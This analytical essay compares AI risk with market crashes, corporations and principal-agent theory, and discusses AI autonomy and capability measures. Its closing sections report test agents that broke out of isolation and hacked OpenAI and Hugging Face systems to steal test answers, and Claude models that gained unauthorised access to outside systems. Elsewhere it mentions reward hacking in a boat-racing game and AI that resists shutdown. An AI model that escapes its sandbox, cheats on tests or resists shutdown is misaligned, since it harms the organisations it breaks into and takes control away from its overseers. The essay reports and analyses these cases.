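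### How much of Rajan's warning came true?

The crisis began in 2007, after the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 1 percent to 5.25 percent in two years and house prices started to fall. In *Revisiting Jackson Hole lessons on finance*, Amol Agrawal (2025) writes that Rajan's prognosis "played out" in 2008. Most of the mechanisms Rajan described did play out, but not the one he cared about most.

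Hidden tail risk was the closest match. The insurer AIG had guaranteed tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities for small fees. Its contracts required it to hand over collateral as the securities' market prices fell, so it ran short of cash before most of them had defaulted. In September 2008 the American government lent it $85 billion to keep it out of bankruptcy.

Rajan had also doubted that banks could supply cash in an emergency. In the crisis they stopped lending to one another because none of them knew who held the losses. He had described how some money market funds, which savers considered as safe as cash, nearly lost their customers' money in 1994. A large fund did lose money in 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

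Banks also followed one another. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance".

Rajan was only half right about which risks the banks would keep. He expected them to hold the most volatile part of each deal, which takes the first losses. But Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch also suffered huge losses on the parts they had rated safest using their own models. They had kept these parts because the returns were too low to attract enough buyers. Rajan also thought emerging economies were perhaps the most likely to be hurt when investors panicked. But the crisis started in the United States and did its most lasting damage in rich countries, while China and India kept growing quickly.

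The evidence for Rajan's main concern, incentives, is mixed. If chief executives gambled because they shared in the gains and not the losses, banks whose chief executives owned a lot of stock should have done better. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz examined nearly a hundred American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) and found no sign that they did. James Cayne, the chairman of Bear Stearns, got $61 million for shares that had once been worth about $1 billion. Yearly bonuses may still have encouraged traders to gamble, but the people in charge seem to have believed the new products were safe. Rajan had tentatively suggested making managers keep some of their own money in what they managed, but this might not have helped much.

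After the crisis, Summers said in *A Conversation on New Economic Thinking* that economics had "forgotten a fair amount that's relevant". He had found far more about the crisis in Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, who wrote about speculative manias decades earlier, than in first-year doctoral courses. He also thought macroeconomists had not kept up with changes in how finance worked. Both complaints are fair, because the old books explained why people would borrow too much, but someone still had to work out who would run out of cash when a new kind of guarantee failed.

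### Selling by formula in 1987

Trading programs are a clearer test of the same question, because most of them automate things that traders already did. Investors have long left instructions with brokers to sell if a price falls to a certain level. *Portfolio insurance*, which American pension funds adopted in the 1980s, was a more refined version of this. As the market fell, a fund used a formula to calculate how much to sell. It usually sold share-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the index. This worked well for a single fund, because it could count on others to buy. But by October 1987, funds worth at least $60 billion were using similar formulas.

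A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady investigated the crash that followed. Prices fell for three days, and by the close on Friday 16 October the insured funds needed to sell at least $12 billion under their formulas. They had sold less than $4 billion, so other traders could guess that much more selling was coming. On Monday the funds sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and the Dow Jones average fell by 22.6 percent, its worst day up to then.

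It is uncertain how much the formulas contributed to the crash. The economist Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20 percent that month, and most of them had little or no portfolio insurance. But the strategy clearly did not work as designed. Its designers had assumed a fund could always sell in small steps, each at a price close to the last, and that stopped being true when many funds had to sell at the same time.

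### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010 the Dow dropped nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took nearly five months to produce a full account. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out after twelve days without a settled explanation. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the final report, which gives this sequence for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies:

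- By 2:30 p.m., investors were nervous about Greek debt. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
- At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares that it owned. The program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
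- High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers and built up about 3,300 contracts.
- Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these to reduce their holdings. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process, and the fund company's program responded to the heavier trading by selling faster. The price fell by about 3 percent.
- Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.
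- At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares, because some traders were buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. When prices moved too far, many firms' safety systems paused their trading programs so staff could investigate. That was sensible for each firm, but it removed many buyers at once. Some orders then traded against *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that dealers posted far from the market price because the rules required them to quote something. A few investors sold shares for a penny each, and others paid $100,000 a share.

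Each of these programs did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) compared the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts that day with the same accounts on the three days before. They found that nobody could pick out the day of the crash from the accounts' holdings alone. On all four days, the traders got rid of half of any holding in about 140 seconds. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, partly through their usual practice of taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could.

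In a simplified version of the loop, each contract the program sells leads to k trades in the next minute as dealers pass it around, and the program responds by selling another 0.09 × k contracts. If k is 5, the program sells 0.45 more contracts for each one sold, and the extra selling dies away. If k is above about 11, it sells more than one, and the selling keeps growing. In the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings.

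The press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a company in Kansas. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said in its defence that its sale was about 1 percent of the day's volume and of a size the market normally absorbed easily. That comparison was reasonable for the whole day but misleading for the 13 minutes between 2:32 and 2:45, when investors reducing their positions sold about 80,000 contracts and those increasing them bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales, so without it there would have been slightly more buying than selling, if everyone else had traded as they did.

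Yet the program sold most of its remaining contracts after the pause, while prices were rising rapidly. The same instructions did little harm once there were buyers. In *Crash Cart*, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Five years later, American prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders from his parents' house in London without meaning to fill them. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

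### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened. Knight's software split large customer orders into small ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough. In 2003 the firm stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later, programmers moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed shares and never retested the rest.

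In July 2012, a technician at Knight installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders with that switch reached the eighth server and turned Power Peg on again. The server kept sending out small orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

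Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those run Power Peg too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

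Limits on what a broker may risk are very old, and a clerk checking each trade by hand would have noticed the problem long before four million trades had gone through. The SEC wrote that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". In 2010 it had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have suitable controls, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate under that rule in March 2012. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. By then other investors had rescued the firm, and it had merged with a rival.

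### Why did the markets recover?

In the Flash Crash, the E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, then rose 6.4 percent in the next 23. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably do little harm to the market's ability to direct money and spread risk. Someone who saw the crash as an old-fashioned panic at higher speed, and so expected little lasting damage, would probably have been right.

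The market recovered partly because the exchange could stop everyone trading at once. The Brady task force had recommended *circuit breakers*, automatic halts after a large fall, and American exchanges adopted them in 1988. The fall on 6 May was too small to trigger the market-wide ones, but the five-second pause applied the same idea to a single contract. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that the pause gave traders time to enter new orders and supply the missing demand. Buyers had money and a fair idea of what a share in a large company was worth, so a short pause was enough to bring them back.

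An older kind of pause worked less well. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast, which made sense while most trading in that share took place there. By 2010 other exchanges had taken much of the business, and they did not slow down. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' hypothesis that this difference made matters worse.

Regulators could fix that quickly. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro (2010), told a Senate committee about plans to pause trading in individual shares, and in June the SEC approved them. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10 percent in five minutes, every American exchange would stop trading it for five minutes.

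The exchanges also undid some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. They could do this because they had a record of every trade and authority over the firms on both sides. The remedy was crude. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* pointed out that many trades at badly depressed prices stood, and the 60 percent cutoff meant that someone who had sold at half price got nothing back.

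Nobody had a comparable power in 2008. Builders had already put up the houses, borrowers had spent the money, and banks had promised the same income to investors around the world. Governments could lend money and offer guarantees, but they could not cancel three years of mortgages. American unemployment did not fall back below 5 percent until 2016.

Circuit breakers have worked fairly well since. American exchanges halted the whole market four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and trading resumed each time. But a pause can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 Chinese regulators introduced a 15-minute halt when share prices fell by 5 percent and an early close when they fell by 7 percent. After the first halt, investors hurried to sell before prices reached the second threshold and the market closed. The market closed early on two of the system's first four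 days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that night.

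## Are corporations and markets already what people fear from AI?

The programs that sold shares in 1987 and 2010 only followed instructions, but the firms that ran them had aims of their own. A large corporation can pursue profit for decades, replace any employee who gets in the way and lobby against laws that would restrain it. That makes corporations a closer precedent for advanced AI than steam or electricity, and the strongest version of the claim that AI only enlarges human problems is based on them. People who make this argument accept that a powerful system with a badly chosen goal is dangerous, but they think companies are such systems and that we have lived with them for centuries.

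The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case that they are. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks every technology start-up would like to behave this way, growing exponentially and wiping out its competitors. The strawberry AI lacks what psychologists call insight, which here means the ability to ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. He argues that corporations lack it too, because markets don't reward the people in charge for using theirs. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

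Chiang concluded that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was a much bigger worry than superintelligent AI. He accepted that technologists' fears of AI were probably genuine, but thought they reflected the technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue.

### Similar comparisons, different conclusions

The novelist Charles Stross made a similar comparison in a talk the same month, "Dude, you broke the future!", but drew a gloomier conclusion. Stross (2017) described corporations as "very old, very slow AIs". Whether they make cars, beer or insurance policies, they need revenue to survive, so they all pursue it. He saw little sign of human-like, self-directed AI arriving soon. But he thought that governments were already failing to control corporations, which bribe politicians and supply regulators with staff, and that the law would do even worse against software that changes faster.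 For example, by the time the European Union's rule on notices about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, appeared in 2011, companies had other ways to track people. If Stross is right, the laws we already use to control corporations should give us little reassurance about AI.

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog post, also explains how a tolerable goal can turn bad. For a long time, companies made money mostly by offering people better products, so profit was a good stand-in for human welfare. It stopped being one once companies had enough power to reshape the world to suit themselves. People who worry about AI describe the same pattern, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to achieve its goal without doing so.

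The statistician Cosma Shalizi was writing about history rather than safety when he argued, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), that the technological *singularity* had already happened. Believers in the singularity expect a period of change so rapid that nobody can foresee what lies beyond it. Shalizi said this period was the industrial revolution, which produced markets and bureaucracies, huge systems for processing information that are indifferent to people and keep expanding. He said these systems have a "drive" to expand but thought words like "purpose" too human for them. Chiang describes corporations in more human terms, since he wants them to wake up and recognise the consequences of what they do.

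In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and a colleague apply the idea to language models. They use *social technology* to mean an arrangement that summarises what many people know so that they can coordinate. Prices are an example. A baker who sees the price of flour rise will use less of it without having to know which harvest failed. Large models similarly summarise a vast body of human writing and let people rearrange it. Farrell and colleagues conclude that such models are not intelligent agents and that making them larger won't change this, though they allow that other systems might one day be agents.

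They say that this increases AI's potential impact. They add that the institutions that tamed earlier social technologies, such as libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banks, exist because people worked hard to create them. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, writes on Programmable Mutter that this view is separate from both *AI 2027* and the normal technology thesis, not a compromise between them. In a November 2026 interview (Sahay 2026, *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*), he complained that AI researchers' fixation on alignment leads them to neglect basic cybersecurity.

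I think the claim that models are not agents has aged worse than the rest of the article. OpenAI released Operator, which types and clicks in a web browser, two months before the article appeared. It released Codex, which carries out multi-step programming tasks, two months after. A library catalogue can't carry out tasks like these. Calling AI a social technology also doesn't settle whether it can act, because bureaucracies are social technologies too, and they collect taxes and fight wars.

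### Can the resemblance show that AI is harmless?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations relentlessly pursue narrow goals, as a future superintelligence would. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on this. But he denied that the resemblance makes fears about AI absurd. Stars and fusion power plants work by the same process, he argued, yet nobody would say that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one.

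A shared mechanism is, if anything, a reason to expect AI to behave like corporations. If companies ignore much of what people value even though the people in them have consciences, an AI system with no people inside it is not obviously safer.

Alexander also objected to explaining the fear as projection. The idea that AI might destroy humanity came largely from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time. Billionaires took it up later. Even if every believer were a ruthless businessman, the belief could still be true. Hollywood actors campaign against global warming, and Hollywood's bad behaviour does not change how carbon dioxide affects the climate.

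Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's point. One, komponisto, said that Chiang was really arguing about capitalism, which Chiang considered dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires consider AI dangerous. On that reading, it hardly matters to Chiang whether AI is also dangerous. Another reader suggested worrying about both capitalism and AI.

The readers are right about Chiang's main subject, and Alexander's reply doesn't refute his criticism of companies. But Chiang did dismiss the fears about superintelligence, as Alexander said. He wrote that the fears being genuine "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". His only general argument for this was that superintelligence is so vague an idea that one could just as easily imagine a kindly genie or a mathematician who proves theorems all day. As another reader replied, if superintelligence could take any of a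 billion forms, we have no grounds for assuming that most are safe.

### What has held corporations back?

Someone could still argue by induction that humanity has survived centuries of corporations and bureaucracies, so it will probably survive AI too. But bureaucracies have contributed to disasters in that time. Farrell and Shalizi recall in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that in Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved. For this history to be reassuring about AI, whatever limited the damage would also have to limit AI.

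Chiang mentions in passing that corporations have one such limit because they "don't operate autonomously". They need employees, who can refuse to do the work or tell outsiders about it. In 2018 several thousand people at Google signed a letter against helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to regulators and the press. But employees often fail to stop or expose wrongdoing. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests, and the investigation that exposed this in 2015 began with road tests by outside researchers, not with a whistleblower.

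A large group of employees can be an effective check on wrongdoing even if each one is unlikely to report it. Suppose a fraud needs the help of 20 employees, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and all respond alike, a 5 percent chance of reporting the fraud remains 5 percent for the whole group. A developer could train the model to refuse far more reliably than a frightened employee would, which would be a better safeguard than relying on employees. But whoever controls the training could also remove the refusal from every copy at once.

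Copying also changes how fast an organisation can grow. A company has to recruit and train people, whereas the owner of an AI model needs only more computers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a theoretical economy in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from mutants that multiply faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model is very simplified, but corporations have no equivalent of these mutants. Employees need wages, so a firm that hired people only to recruit more people would soon go bankrupt.

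Companies are also slow. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone by dividing up the work, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. Ten thousand average physicists probably wouldn't have come up with general relativity either. A future AI might combine a company's numbers with speed and exceptional ability.

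People inside large organisations also work against one another. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's plan for AI, predicted in 2025 that managers would be able to command up to millions of AI agents that obey in unison. *AI as Social Technology* answers that carrying out orders is only part of what a bureaucracy does. Officials also weigh goals that can't be measured on the same scale, such as winning a war and supplying civilians, and a leader's order may make no sense in a particular town. Factions will also use AI against each other, much as the US Navy has reason to tell Congress when the Air Force wants an expensive vanity project.

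That is a good answer to people who expect AI to make government run smoothly. But it is much less reassuring about abuses, because an executive who wants a thousand agents to destroy evidence doesn't need them to be good at balancing competing goals.

Competition authorities often catch price-fixing cartels by promising leniency to the first company that confesses and betrays the others. But Hadfield and Koh report that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high in repeated games without anyone telling them to, and that there is real-world evidence of this from German petrol stations. If the algorithms learned this by themselves, offering leniency wouldn't help, because no executive would have a secret meeting to confess.

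### Where is AI easier to control?

The law treats a corporation as a person. Since 1844, people in Britain have been able to register a company for a fee, and it can then own property, sign contracts and go to court. AI agents generally cannot do these things in their own name, so they have to act through a person or company. This restrains them a little, though an agent with access to its owner's bank account may not need its own. Because the agent is not a legal person, a court cannot fine it and has to decide whether the developer, operator or user is responsible.

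Governments can close or break up a company, but they are often slow to do it. The East India Company's army began conquering Bengal in 1757, and the British Parliament did not take India away from the company until 1858. A developer can delete an AI model in minutes if the only copies are on its own servers, but nobody can reliably delete it once thousands of people have downloaded it.

A very capable system might also resist being shut down. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* suggests that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier than unplugging such a system. Pausing an exchange is simple, as the five-second halt in 2010 showed, but keeping it closed would be hard because so many people depend on it. Keeping an ordinary, obedient AI system switched off would be hard for the same reason if thousands of hospitals and banks relied on it.

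AI's clearest advantage over corporations is that it is easier to inspect. Developers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, change a single word and record everything it does, whereas investigators cannot rerun a board meeting with one fact changed to see whether the directors would still have approved a fraud. Developers can also look inside the model, although *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even a full view of an AI agent's internal states would not reliably reveal its intentions. The tests are useful as long as the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested, and judging whether it does requires evidence about its goals.

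### The principal–agent problem

Economists have studied the *principal–agent problem* for decades. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and whose work the principal cannot fully observe.

Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer. A careful repair has a 90 percent chance of lasting the winter, and a careless one has a 60 percent chance. A roof that lasts is worth $10,000 to the owner, so care is worth an extra $3,000 on average, and it takes $1,000 worth of the roofer's time. But if the owner pays a fixed fee and never checks the work, the roofer is $1,000 better off being careless. A bonus for a roof that lasts can fix this. Care raises the roofer's chance of getting the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the roofer is better off being careful if the bonus is more than about $3,333. The owner can lower the fixed fee to offset the bonus.

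The bonus works because anybody can see a leak. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives examples where the measurable part of a job is a bad guide to the rest. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to invent faults. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, because the reward would draw effort away from teaching that is harder to measure.

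AI developers face the same difficulty when they write a *reward function*, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such a formula to an *incomplete contract*, one that doesn't cover everything that might happen. A contract for 100 pounds of peas may not mention hurricanes, or even say that the peas must not be rotten. Economists found long ago that complete contracts are usually impossible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect flawed reward functions to be just as routine, so they advise designing for the flaws from the start.

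One textbook solution is to sell the business to the agent. A roofer who owns the house will work carefully without a bonus. The equivalent for AI would be to give the system everything people value as its own goal, but developers don't know how to write that down.

The economic theory also assumes an agent like the roofer, who wants money, has a reputation to lose and can be held to the agreement by a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying somebody to carry boxes across a room when a vase turns up in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but a person walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Unlike that robot, a language model trained on human writing can predict that people would object to a broken vase. But an AI system has no wages to lose, and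 predicting the objection doesn't by itself give it a reason to avoid the vase.

Unlike employers, AI developers can try to choose what their agent wants. An employer has to accept that the roofer likes money and free time, while a developer can retrain a model that behaves badly. But Hadfield and Koh warn that developers cannot be sure what a trained system is optimising for, and that the system may not let them alter it.

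Often, though, an ordinary company provides the AI, and then the old theory fits well. Many providers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that a customer who sees only the finished answer cannot tell how much effort went into it, and that paying by the token gives the provider too little reason to make that effort. It proposes contracts that reward quality instead, much like the roofer's bonus.

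### What if both fears are right?

In 2021 Chiang said that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". According to NAB Amplify's summary of his later essay in *The New Yorker*, he still doubted that AI would develop its own goals and prevent people from turning it off, but he thought it dangerous to the extent that it increases the power of capitalism.

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want people to deal with these two kinds of problem separately. They imagine an AI assistant that could give each doctor more time to listen to patients, or that managers could use to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. A better model would not settle which of these happens. But their own examples show that the two kinds of problem are hard to separate. They class flattery by chatbots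 as a technological problem, then explain that developers choose to train models that please users. One of their readers rightly objected that cheap hacking and biological weapons would be dangerous whoever owned the technology.

A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Strict competition law might stop one AI company from dominating the economy, but it might also leave more companies racing to release systems they don't understand. An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would solve the owner's principal–agent problem, but the public would lose the protection it gets when employees refuse orders. If Google could have given the drone work to obedient AI agents in 2018, it would have had much less reason to worry about how many of its staff signed the letter.

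## Does it matter that AI can act without a person deciding each step?

The Google employees who objected to the drone contract had influence because the company needed them to do the work. Many safeguards depend on people being needed in this way. A harmful plan usually requires a person to carry out some step, and some plans fail because that person objects on moral grounds, lacks the skill, or fears punishment by an employer or a court.

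People who argue that familiar remedies will work for AI often assume that a person decides each step, and autonomy puts that assumption in doubt. It doesn't necessarily undermine the rest of the continuity argument. Greed may still be the motive when a program acts unsupervised, and firms may still need decades to reorganise around AI.

### One payment, handled three ways

Suppose a supplier emails a company to say that its bank account has changed and asks for the next payment to go to the new one. Thieves often send such emails.

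If the company uses AI only as a tool, a clerk might ask a language model to summarise the invoice. The clerk then decides whether the email looks odd, phones the supplier and types in the payment. A clerk who helps a thief risks being sacked and prosecuted.

If the company uses a supervised agent, the agent reads the email, updates the account number and prepares the payment, and the clerk presses "approve". The clerk can still refuse and is still accountable for the payment. But the clerk now sees the agent's summary instead of the email, and might review 400 summaries in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds.

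When an unsupervised agent pays a fraudulent request sent by email, no employee has a chance to become suspicious or refuse. No clerk can take a bribe either, which is an advantage. The company still has a limit on payment size, the bank's fraud checks, a log of what happened and the right to sue. But somebody set up the limit and the checks before the email arrived, and the log and the lawsuit help only after the money has gone.

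### Landmines and a worm

People have long built machines that do harm without anyone deciding each step. A landmine goes off without anyone deciding when, and its victim may be a farmer thirty years after a soldier laid it. Mines and other leftover explosives still kill or injure several thousand people a year. In 1997 governments agreed on a treaty that bans making, stockpiling and laying anti-personnel mines, since people still make the decisions at those steps. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and five countries that border Russia have recently left.

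On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It checked whether a machine already had a copy. But Morris worried that administrators would keep it out by making their machines falsely report that they had one, so he programmed it to install itself one time in seven regardless. At that rate, a machine that received 70 visits would end up with about ten extra copies, and computers slowed until they were useless. The usual estimate, a rough guess, is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. A friend of Morris sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

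Morris lost control of his program within hours, but ordinary remedies worked well. Programmers took the worm apart and circulated fixes within days. It could enter a computer only by the few routes Morris had written into it, so administrators stopped it by closing them. The American government paid for a permanent emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, and a court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a $10,050 fine.

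Autonomy alone had reduced the need for people less than it seemed to, because it still took a willing soldier to lay a mine and a competent programmer to write a computer worm.

### What general ability adds

An AI system that can write new code may look for another way to break in when the first is blocked, so a single fix is no longer enough to stop it. The person who starts the system also doesn't need to intend the harm or have the skill to cause it.

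Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risk to people increases as they give an AI agent more control. That is plausible for any given agent, but it doesn't work for ranking different machines, because a thermostat is completely autonomous and harmless. The danger depends on what the system can do while nobody is checking.

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of that ability. It finds out how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's *time horizon*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers,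 compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025.

The 27 hours are the time a human would need for the task, not the time an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people in METR's comparison, like new employees, also start each task without knowing the project, so someone who already knew it would often need less time. "Half the time" is an average over very different tasks. For example, GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

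The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the length of tasks AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

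Success half the time is also a low standard for letting a system work unsupervised. One of the researchers behind the measure, writing for METR (2026), points out that some work is worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Errors also add up over a long job, so even an agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about two times in three.

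Real work is harder for agents than METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares in-house data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's own figure for the same models and 41 times Google's.

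Agents are weaker still where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. This supports the view that humans will remain necessary for a good while. It is less reassuring about computer security, where it is possible to check whether an attempt to break into a system succeeded.

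### Driverless cars

Nobody approves each turn a driverless car makes, and ordinary regulation has worked fairly well for driverless cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is too few miles to conclude much about deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over that distance.

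On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

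California has taken stronger action before. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival owned mostly by General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

With driverless cars, the state can hold a company responsible instead of a driver. The company is easy to identify and has money to lose, and the state can withdraw its permit. Police and passengers can see when the cars drive badly. Each car can hit only what is near it, so regulators can learn from small accidents before there are large ones. The software is also built only to drive. It may misread a road closure, but it won't hack into the traffic light system to get past a red light.

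### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model for internal use only, could attack software. OpenAI's technical report says that the company ran the models as agents in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show their true abilities. The agents got around the isolation and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they did this to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

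Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment* compares the agents' behaviour to that of an experienced human attacker, who weighs alternatives and adapts when the first approach fails. The Morris worm couldn't weigh alternatives or adapt after a failure.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. It had reported the attack to the FBI with no idea "who, or what" was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. Nobody had wanted the attack, no human expert had carried it out, and for at least five days the victim could not tell the public whom to hold accountable.

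Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January 2026 that the company identified no earlier than August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

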